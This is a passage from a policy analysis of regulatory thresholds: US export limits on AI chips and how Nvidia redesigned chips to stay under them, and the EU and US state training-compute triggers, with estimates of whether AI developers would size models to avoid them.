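| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed, normally refused |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Seller must notify the Bureau first |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Seller must notify the Bureau first |
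| 2,400 to 4,800 | Under 1.6 | Outside the control |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Under 3.2 | Outside the control |
| Under 1,600 | Any | Outside the control |

The Bureau of Industry and Security added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If Nvidia had divided the H100 into four chips, each would have had a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800. But each would also have had a quarter of the silicon, so its density would have stayed at about 19, far above 5.92. Hog farmers could avoid their threshold by building two barns on separate sites, but the density measure prevents chipmakers from avoiding theirs by splitting a chip in the same way.

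### RTX 4090 D: 2 percent under the line

To avoid restricting ordinary consumer electronics as they got faster, the Bureau exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres and had a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia's best graphics card for gamers, the RTX 4090, has a TPP of about 5,285, so Nvidia could export it to China only after notifying the Bureau.

At the end of 2023 Nvidia announced the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market, with a TPP of about 4,707. Nvidia had switched off some of the RTX 4090's processing units, which cut computing power by 11 percent, a difference gamers would hardly notice. The amount and speed of the memory stayed the same.

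The card also avoided the licence requirement because it was not designed or marketed for data centres. Its performance density is about 7.7, and a data-centre chip with the same figures would have needed a licence. Buyers can still use gaming cards for AI, however, and the cap of 4,800 limits the computing power of each card but not the number of cards a buyer can acquire.

### H20: less computing power, faster memory

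For data centres, Nvidia offered China the H20, which belongs to the same Hopper family as the H100 but has roughly 15 percent of its computing power. The H20's TPP is about 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, under the limit of 3.2.

The density rule affected how Nvidia could cut performance. At a TPP of 2,368, a chip needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon to keep its density below 3.2, which is close to the largest single piece that factories can print. The H20 has the same 814-square-millimetre area as the H100, with most of its computing capacity unused. Unused silicon counts towards the area, so Nvidia could lower the density by disabling parts of a large chip but not by making a smaller one.

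The 2023 rules did not limit how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100, at 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with 3,350. The H20 also has the same chip-to-chip bandwidth as the H100, 900 gigabytes a second, which would have exceeded the 2022 limit.

The H20 was a poor chip for training but a good one for running finished models, where memory speed matters most. To produce each word or part of a word, the chip has to read through the whole model. An H20 can read a 70-gigabyte model about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, which limits how fast either can write a single answer. When a chip serves many users at once, each read serves all of them, so computing power matters more.

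| Chip | Original | What Nvidia cut | Limit it had to stay below | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Chip-to-chip bandwidth, 600 to 400 GB/s | 600 | Performance of 4,992 |
| H800 | H100 | Chip-to-chip bandwidth, 900 to 400 GB/s | 600 | Performance of about 15,800 |
| RTX 4090 D | RTX 4090 | TPP, 5,285 to 4,707 | 4,800 | Memory size and speed |
| H20 | H100 | TPP, about 15,800 to 2,368 | 2,400 | Chip-to-chip bandwidth, with faster memory |

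### A ban on the H20, and its reversal

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular cut-off and it still let China do AI, she would put it under export controls the next day. Around the same time, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was working closely with the government on products that complied.

The government took another 16 months to act on the H20. In April 2025, under a new administration, it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip, or any other chip that matched its memory or chip-to-chip bandwidth, to China. This brought back bandwidth as a test, which officials had dropped in 2023. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and supplies it could no longer use. In May, Huang said the company could not modify the Hopper design any further.

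The ban lasted about three months. In July the government told Nvidia it would grant the licences, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, defended the decision by calling the H20 only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*.

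Lutnick judged the H20 against Nvidia's other products, while Raimondo had asked what China could do with a redesigned chip. By Lutnick's standard, a chip becomes safer to export each time Nvidia launches a better one, even if it is just as useful to China as before.

### The H200 and a rule that discourages redesign

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with the US government taking 25 percent of the sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The H200 has faster memory than the H100 but the same computing power, so its TPP is almost seven times the H20's.

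The Bureau of Industry and Security formally changed its policy in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now consider licences for China case by case, instead of normally refusing them, if a chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The agency gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the limit just above that of an existing chip.

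Several conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's new policy make it hard to design a chip to fit:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers for use at home.
- The applicant must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch.
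- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.

A chip made only for China, like the A800 or the H20, would fail the sales conditions. Its quota would be half its American sales, which would be zero. The rule also requires a laboratory test, whereas officials in 2022 relied on the figures in brochures, though Nvidia had never needed false figures to avoid the limits.

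Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that they "should evolve with changes in technology", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia praised the policy as a "thoughtful balance". A group of Democratic senators warned that the chips could help China's military and its cyberattacks.

By then Beijing was encouraging Chinese firms to buy domestic chips. The United States cleared ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but they held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then announced in November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong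 Kong for permission to enter the mainland, Financial Express reports.

### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security was already worried that Chinese firms could buy chips through foreign subsidiaries or rent computing time abroad, but it did not restrict renting at the time.

BIS set another threshold on November 16, 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is the computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s. The rule was due to take effect on publication in the Federal Register.

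The new threshold counts computing power in use, so making each chip weaker would not help. Customers would need more of the weaker chips to reach the same total. The total covers both single data centres and linked ones, much as the livestock rules count adjoining hog farms with one owner as a single farm. If it leaves out unlinked sites, a company could still rent 700 chips at each of several places, but it would struggle to train one large model across them because the chips would exchange data too slowly.

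### How selling chips differs from training a model

Nvidia had an unusually strong reason to stay below the limits. China accounted for 13 percent of its revenue before the restrictions tightened, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026), and that was about $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. A chip above the limit normally could not be exported to China, whereas an AI developer that crosses a legal trigger on training compute takes on extra duties but can still sell its model.

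Getting below the limit also cost Nvidia little. It could disable part of a chip it already made and keep selling the full version everywhere else, so only Chinese customers got the weaker product. They could often make up the difference by buying more chips. In the earlier model's terms, F was very large and k was small. By contrast, a developer that trains a smaller model to stay below a compute trigger has a weaker model to offer all its customers, unless it also trains a larger one.

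Chips are also easier to measure than training runs. Nvidia makes many copies of each design, and the specification fixes their TPP before production, so the company could aim for 2,368 against a limit of 2,400. A training run happens once, and its total compute depends on how long the developer continues it. A developer that wanted to stay below a trigger would have to track compute during the run and be willing to stop.

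## Compute triggers and the record of model sizes so far

Laws that single out large AI models measure size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union places extra duties on developers once a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set their triggers at 10^26. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 35 percent of their rated speed would reach 10^25 in about 33 days. At an assumed $2 an hour for each chip, this would cost about $16 million, and a run of 10^26 would cost about $160 million.

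### The European trigger

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) on models with "systemic risk". Article 51 bases this category on a model's capabilities. Because capabilities are hard to measure, it also presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The total includes computation used to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and generating artificial training data.

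Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that the model will pass it. The developer can argue in the notice that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument.

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still fall under the rules. The Commission can designate it if its capabilities or impact match those of the largest models, much as American regulators can designate a mid-sized hog farm as a significant polluter. The criteria include the model's benchmark results and its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 business users in the EU have access. But the Commission may not use this power soon. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document that listed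 the designation criteria among the rules the Commission had given lower priority for the year.

A developer below the trigger avoids the duties attached to systemic-risk models. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists these as evaluating the models, assessing and reducing risks, testing the models against deliberate attacks, reporting serious incidents to the European Commission and protecting the models from theft. The Commission describes the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice as relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models".

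Developers of smaller general-purpose models must still document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission has begun to enforce these duties too. In August 2026 its AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published an adequate summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

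The Commission could not enforce any of the rules for general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can now demand documents, test a model and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 percent figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. The Brussels Times' account of the Commission's July enforcement statement names no models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first formal requests to August 24, while Mondaq dates them to August 29. One set of requests concerned safety and security. The Commission has not named the recipients, although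 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Outsiders therefore cannot check their estimates of who is above the trigger against an official list.

### The American triggers

The American figure comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. It required companies to tell the federal government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. They also had to report how they protected the model and how it performed in safety tests. The order set a lower trigger of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

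The three state laws kept both the number and the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", and added a revenue test. A company whose model passes 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", but most of the duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls the threshold definitions in the three laws "materially identical".

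| Law | Trigger | What a developer under it avoids | Highest fine | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and security duties | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; with revenue above $500 million, also a published safety framework | $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
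| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | The same, plus a yearly outside audit for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million | Filing from 2027, framework and audit from 2028 |

For a company with little revenue, passing 10^26 adds few obligations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the company to publish a short report when it releases the model, giving a website, a contact method, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. The company must also report critical safety incidents and not punish employees who raise concerns. The Act's main fines apply only to large developers. California likewise requires transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections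 from every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

A large developer in Illinois has much more to do:

- From 2027 it must file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs.
- From 2028 it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year.
- It must send the state regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models.

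Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers in Illinois and New York have 72 hours to report an incident, while those in California have 15 days.

The full set of duties therefore applies only to companies above both thresholds. A company with $900 million in revenue can avoid all these duties by keeping every model under 10^26 operations, and one with a larger model can avoid most of them by keeping its revenue under $500 million. Moving revenue to a sister company doesn't help, because the laws count the revenue of affiliates.

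The laws count the compute used in later work on a model as well as in the original training run. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. A model can therefore be under the trigger when it comes out and pass it months later. New York's law, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also covers a developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the trigger.

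Lawmakers shrank the notch during negotiations. New York's original text covered models above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the 2026 amendment replaced the compute test for large developers with the revenue test and cut the highest fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. A California Assembly committee analysis records the same cut for SB 53, from $10 million to $1 million. According to the National Law Review, California's Department of Technology must also review the definitions every year, so the trigger may change.

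### How many models are above the triggers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has identified 33 that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and it estimates the total for 25 of them. It lists another 22 that it believes fall below that level but cannot rule out. The list stops at about the middle of 2025, so the number today must be higher.

| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Models | Examples |
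|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10^25 | 9 | Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus |
| 2 to 5 × 10^25 | 10 | GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B |
| 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 4 | GPT-4.5, Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| Above 10^26 | 2 | Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 |

Only Grok-3, from xAI, is clearly above the American trigger, at 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch estimates 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, but says the true total could be from 0.5 to 2 × 10^26. The eight models without a figure include OpenAI's o1 and o3. Both use extra compute while answering, so their test scores are a poor guide to how much compute was used to train them.

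Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, each range with 90 percent confidence. The first range is roughly three to nine times Epoch's count. Kumar and Manning estimated how much computing power will be available for AI and how much of it will go to training, then divided the training share among models of different sizes following the pattern of 2017 to 2023.

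A fixed trigger set near the frontier in 2023 will by then cover models far from it. Kumar and Manning also counted models relative to the largest one of their time. About 7 models a year use at least a third of the largest model's compute, 15 use at least a tenth and just over 20 use at least a thirtieth. These counts stay roughly level from year to year, though with wide uncertainty. Kumar and Manning's forecast assumes that developers will keep dividing up compute as they did before the laws existed, so it doesn't account for avoidance.

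### Models with totals just under 10^25

Few developers report a model's total training compute, so it is hard to tell from their reports whether any are sizing models to stay just under 10^25 and avoid the European duties. Epoch credits only one of its 25 figures directly to a developer's announcement, the 1.0 × 10^25 that the American company Inflection gave for Inflection-2 in November 2023. A model at exactly 10^25 would escape the presumption, which applies only above that figure. But EU negotiators did not agree on the number until December 2023, so Inflection can hardly have been aiming for it.

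Meta's video generator, Movie Gen, is a closer match. Epoch describes its reported compute as slightly under 10^25, and Meta announced it in October 2024, after the AI Act had become law. But three months earlier Meta had released Llama 3.1-405B, at nearly four times the trigger. The duties apply to each model separately, so Meta could still have wanted to keep Movie Gen below the trigger, but the size of Llama suggests the company was probably not trying hard to avoid it.

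Epoch's estimates also put two models from the French company Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, over the trigger: Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 and its successor at 2.1 × 10^25. The first estimate is fragile because Epoch calculated it from the cost of training and a cloud company's prices. If Mistral paid 15 percent more for each chip-hour than Epoch assumed, the model would fall under the trigger. An error of that size would not bring the second estimate under it.

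Apertus, an open model that Swiss public universities released in 2025, really does fall short. For a language model, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training compute can be estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. Processing each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how the parameters should change takes about four more operations. The largest version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations, 37 percent below the European trigger of 10^25.

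That is a natural size for such a model. Meta's Llama-3 70B has the same number of parameters and was trained on about as many tokens, and Meta released it in April 2024, more than a year before the European duties applied. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. Developers in three parts of the world have used far fewer, so models would probably cluster at 6 to 8 × 10^24 operations even without any law.

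A falling total can mislead in the same way. Researchers at Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out earlier that year and which they put at 6.4 × 10^25. They reasoned that reinforcement learning was then a cheaper way for OpenAI to improve its models than a larger initial run, and that competition left it little time to scale up both. They expected the next generation to use more compute again. California enacted its 10^26 trigger a month after GPT-5 came out, so a chart of OpenAI's totals would have shown the training compute of its main model falling at about the time the law was enacted.

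### Why a bunching test would find little

A bunching test needs many firms near the threshold. The study of American air permits covered more than 46,000 plants, but only a few AI models fall near either trigger.

Suppose that without a law, 12 models would have landed between half and twice the trigger, six on each side. If half the developers above the trigger cut their training runs to get under it, which would be far more avoidance than among hog farmers, nine models would be below and three above. Even if researchers knew every model's training compute exactly, chance alone would put nine or more of 12 models below the trigger about 7 percent of the time, so the result would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

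Researchers don't know the totals exactly, which makes the problem much worse. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch estimates a model's compute from its scores on standard tests. When Epoch checked the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In five of the seven checks it lists, the true total was below 10^25, and the method put two of those five above that level. One was Qwen-2.5 72B, which the method placed at 1.5 × 10^25, nearly twice its true total.

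If a model truly used 0.9 × 10^25 operations, and estimates of its compute have a standard deviation of a factor of two on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the estimates fall between half and twice the true value. An estimate exceeds the 10^25 trigger if it is too high by a factor of more than 1/0.9, or 1.11. That is ln(1.11) ÷ ln(2), or 0.15 standard deviations, and a normally distributed error exceeds it 44 percent of the time.

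| True training compute | Chance that the estimate is above 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 × 10^25 | 2% |
| 0.5 × 10^25 | 16% |
| 0.9 × 10^25 | 44% |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 55% |
| 2 × 10^25 | 84% |

Near the trigger, an estimate is little better than chance at showing which side a model is on. If 20 developers all stopped at 0.9 × 10^25, only two or three of their models would get estimates between 0.8 and 1.0 × 10^25, and the rest would be too scattered for the cluster to show on a chart. Better information helps, but even with a standard deviation of 20 percent, the estimate for a model at 0.9 × 10^25 would be above the trigger 28 percent of the time.

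Whether some models fall above or below the trigger also depends on judgement. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of the compute of GPT-4, which is 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 and so under the trigger. Epoch entered it at 1.0 × 10^25, reasoning that because it was better than Inflection-2, it had probably used at least as much compute. This is sensible, but a bunching test using Epoch's figure would put the model on the other side of the trigger from where Inflection's statement puts it.

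Epoch's search method could also hide avoidance. Epoch set out to find models above 10^25, so it has looked less thoroughly for those just below, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* acknowledges that its coverage depends on what developers make public. If a developer trains a model to 0.9 × 10^25 and publishes no figure, the model may appear only among the 22 uncertain cases, or not at all. The Massachusetts chemical reports had a similar gap, because plants dropped out of the record once they fell below the threshold.

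Even with perfect data, researchers would have to work out what developers would have done without the law. Model sizes have grown so fast that one year's distribution is a poor guide to the next year's. The European trigger is about half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, so companies trying to match GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 would have ended up near the trigger anyway. Six models on Epoch's list are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, just above the trigger, where there should be a gap if developers were avoiding it.

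There is also no unaffected group to compare with. The Clean Air Act's thresholds vary by place, but Article 2 of the AI Act covers any general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its developer is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). A developer could keep a model out of Europe, but then it would have no reason under EU law to limit the model's size. Kumar and Manning's forecast assumes no avoidance, so it could serve as a counterfactual, but its range for 2028, 103 to 306, is too wide. If 20 developers stayed under 10^25 and the count came to 180 instead of 200, both numbers would fall within that range.

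The AI Office could do better than outside researchers, because developers of general-purpose models must document for it the computing resources they used in training, even for models below 10^25. It could compare those figures with chip records and training logs, and look for runs that ended just short of that threshold. With so few models, it would probably learn more from individual cases than from a count.

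## Whether AI developers would size training runs to stay under a trigger

There is too little data on past AI models to show whether developers avoid compute triggers, but the economic model used earlier for factories can help estimate which developers would gain by avoiding one. In that model, a firm shrinks to the threshold when the profit it gives up is smaller than F, the cost of being regulated. An AI developer gives up profit by training a smaller and usually weaker model.

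### What a smaller run costs

Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year. At the fivefold rate, a developer that cuts a planned run to a third of its size gives up about eight months of growth (ln 3 ÷ ln 5 = 0.68 years). At the fourfold rate, it gives up nine and a half months. No single company's training compute grows this steadily, and OpenAI used less to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but the figures roughly indicate how far behind its rivals a developer would fall.

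To compare that delay with F, it has to be put in money. Suppose that every doubling of training compute adds the same amount to a model's value, and that the developer has planned the run at the size where a little more compute would only just pay for itself. If the planned run is r times the trigger, cutting it to the trigger costs:

net loss = A × (r ln r − r + 1)

Here A is the cost of a run exactly at the trigger, about $16 million for 10^25 FLOP at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. The r ln r term is the value the developer loses, and r − 1 is what it saves on compute.

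| Planned run (FLOP) | Growth given up by cutting to 10^25 | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 3 weeks | $0.08 million |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 6 weeks | $0.3 million |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 3 months | $1.7 million |
| 2 × 10^25 | 5 months | $6 million |
| 3 × 10^25 | 8 months | $21 million |
| 10^26 | 17 months | $224 million |
| 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) | 28 months | $2.1 billion |

Public estimates of the compliance cost F are rough. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might get around the EU AI Act, cites estimates that compliance costs as much as €400,000, or adds as much as 17 percent to development costs. Neither estimate is specific to models with systemic risk. If F were about $400,000, a developer would cut its run only if it had planned to use less than 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP. If F were 17 percent of the cost of the run, that limit would be about 1.9 × 10^25. If staff and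 experiments tripled the cost of development, F would triple too, and the limit would be about 3.4 × 10^25.

The range of planned runs that a developer would cut to stay under the American trigger is proportionally narrower, because a run of 10^26 operations costs ten times as much as one of 10^25. If the state laws added $2 million to a developer's costs, it would cut its run only if it had planned to use less than about 1.16 × 10^26 operations.

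The formula probably overstates how many developers would shrink their training runs. It assumes that they could have trained a larger model but chose not to. A developer short of chips or cash would have trained a larger model if it could, so it loses real value from the first operation it cuts. The formula also leaves out competition, and a model that falls just behind a rival's may lose most of its customers.

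### Who would shrink and who would not

The companies most likely to stay under the trigger are those whose first model above 10^25 FLOP would exceed it only slightly. They would have to hire evaluators and write a safety framework for a single model, and could avoid both by making the training run slightly smaller. Nine of Epoch's 25 estimates are between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so this group is not negligible, though developers trained all nine models before the European Commission could enforce the duties.

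A leading laboratory has much less reason to shrink its training runs to stay under the trigger. Its runs use many times the trigger amount of compute, and its work on earlier models already covers most of what the rules require. The third draft of the EU's code of practice would have reduced the remaining work further by letting a company that had completed the safety work for one model skip it for derived models that were no more capable and added no new risks.

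American duties fall mostly on the company, so a large developer gains nothing by shrinking one model while it has another above 10^26. European duties apply to each model, so a large company has some reason to keep its smaller models under 10^25.

A developer trying to keep up with the frontier can't stay below a trigger for long. If its planned runs grew fivefold a year, they would go from the trigger to 1.9 times that size in under five months, after which it would no longer be worth shrinking them. A hog farmer, by contrast, can stay below a size cutoff for decades by keeping 2,400 animals. The developers most likely to stay below a trigger for years are those whose customers don't need the largest models, such as companies that specialise in one language or industry. Many of them would have trained small models anyway.

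The environmental and chip cases suggest that developers would stay under a trigger when doing so requires little sacrifice. With a trigger at 10^25 FLOP, a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 would have to give up little compute. A developer planning 10^26 would have to give up most of it, and would be closer to xAI in Mississippi, which accepted major-source status rather than lose a large share of its electricity.

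### Capability that the count may miss

The calculation assumes that less training compute means a less valuable model. If a developer can make up the lost capability in ways that don't count towards the trigger, avoidance becomes cheaper and more developers would choose it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four such gaps:

- **Fine-tuning.** A developer gives an existing model so much further training that it becomes substantially more capable, while the law counts only the original run.
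- **Reuse.** A new model learns from an existing one and needs less compute of its own.
- **Expansion.** A developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again.
- **Inference.** The model uses more compute on each answer after its release.

All four techniques are ordinary, and developers mostly use them for reasons unrelated to the law. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a remedy for each.

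| Gap | Estimated saving in training compute | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Not estimated | Count it towards the American trigger once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, in one step or several, and require a report at that point |
| Reuse | Up to 10 times | Cover any model that learned from one above the trigger, even if the developer never released the original; also lower the trigger for reused models tenfold, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU |
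| Expansion | 20 to 76 percent | Lower the trigger for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^24, or to be cautious, 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 |
| Inference | About 100 times, and 1,000 to 10,000 times in maths and coding | Convert unusually high compute per answer into the training compute it replaces, and add that to the total |

When they wrote, President Biden's executive order was in force, and it did not say whether fine-tuning counted. The three state laws that followed count later training, and the EU counts it if it is done before release, so legislators have largely closed the first gap. The Commission has partly closed the second. Its guidelines treat a smaller model as part of the original's life cycle if the same company derived it, but not if another company did, according to *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025). The inference gap is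 still open. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing rules and found that none imposes a duty based on compute used after training.

Pistillo and Villalobos derived their 15 percent figure from published research on how a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. Random variation in that error is about 1 percent, so they looked for a 2 percent improvement to be confident that a model had really improved, which takes 14.4 percent more compute. They didn't want to count all fine-tuning because it usually takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, and people had already published more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

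An exemption for fine-tuning below 15 percent would create a second threshold. A developer could train a model to just under 10^26 operations and add 14 percent more, and the total of about 1.13 × 10^26 would not count as crossing the trigger. Pistillo and Villalobos give an example in which the 15 percent rule makes a model of 1.5 × 10^25 subject to the American trigger. By their method of adding the two amounts, reaching the trigger would take another 8.5 × 10^25 operations, nearly six times the original run.

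The tenfold adjustment for reuse seems too large. In Pistillo and Villalobos's chart of language models, the best reused models match ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Several of the tenfold figures compare model sizes rather than training compute. If the true saving is 2.5-fold, a trigger of 10^24 operations would cover reused models equivalent to an ordinary model trained with 2.5 × 10^24, a quarter of the European trigger. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure savings.

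To apply a lower trigger to reused models, regulators would also need to know how the developer trained them. A company that concealed the reuse would get a trigger ten times higher, so regulators would need to inspect training records, not just the compute total. When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, fewer than 40 organizations had trained a model above 10^24, which they considered manageable. They also warned that the number could grow quickly, since a team of six had built one of the reused models they cite.

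They concede that avoiding a trigger through inference may not save money. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations instead of 10^26, which saves about $158 million, and compensates by using a thousand times more compute per answer. If each answer then costs a dollar more, the saving is gone after 158 million answers. The method suits a few very hard questions better than a popular chatbot. It would also be hard to police in maths and coding, where heavy inference can replace so much training that regulators might have to watch hundreds of smaller models.

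The effect on risk depends on how a developer stays under the trigger. A developer that trains a smaller model uses less compute and probably gets a less capable model. One that reaches the same capability through reuse may have avoided the trigger lawfully without reducing the risk. Meyers and colleagues argue that a smaller model derived from a larger one probably inherits its risks. A developer that leaves some of its runs out of the total reports a false figure.

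### Asking for a higher trigger

Developers can also lobby to raise the trigger. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a three-page position paper by Microsoft, or at least its German subsidiary, asks the Commission to raise the European trigger from 10^25 to 10^26, ideally before the duties began in August 2025. The subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's economy ministry on June 23, 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register.

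Raising the trigger tenfold would have exempted 23 of the 25 models for which Epoch has estimates, leaving only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 above it. According to the formula above, a developer planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would lose about $65 million by shrinking it to stay under the present trigger. A successful campaign to raise the trigger would spare the developer that loss on this model and every later one. Its rivals would benefit just as much, which weakens each company's reason to pay for the campaign. The Commission had not raised the trigger by August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the duties.

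Microsoft says the current trigger is too blunt and covers less capable models than the law intended. It wants the Commission to stop counting the compute used to generate artificial training data, because a developer may use only part of that data and can't separate out the compute behind that part. That may be a real difficulty, but excluding this compute would lower some models' totals without any change in how developers train them. Microsoft also wants an optional capability test that would exempt a model above the trigger from the duties if it performed modestly.

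The paper also gives an example of harmful avoidance. If the law counts all further training, a developer with a model just below 10^25 operations might skip small safety changes to stay under the trigger. A model trained with 9.8 × 10^24 operations would pass it after safety training that added 3 percent. Microsoft has an interest in making this argument, but the incentive exists, because safety training often comes last and the last few percent of a run is the easiest part to cut. The 15 percent exemption that Pistillo and Villalobos propose would remove this incentive for most models.

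### Borrowing remedies from environmental law

Regulators could require a short report from developers below the trigger, much as EPA asks states to watch synthetic minors at 80 percent of the threshold. For AI models, a band starting at 80 percent would be too narrow, because it would begin at 8 × 10^24 operations and just miss Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24. A band starting at 5 × 10^24 would cover both that model and the Swiss model Apertus.

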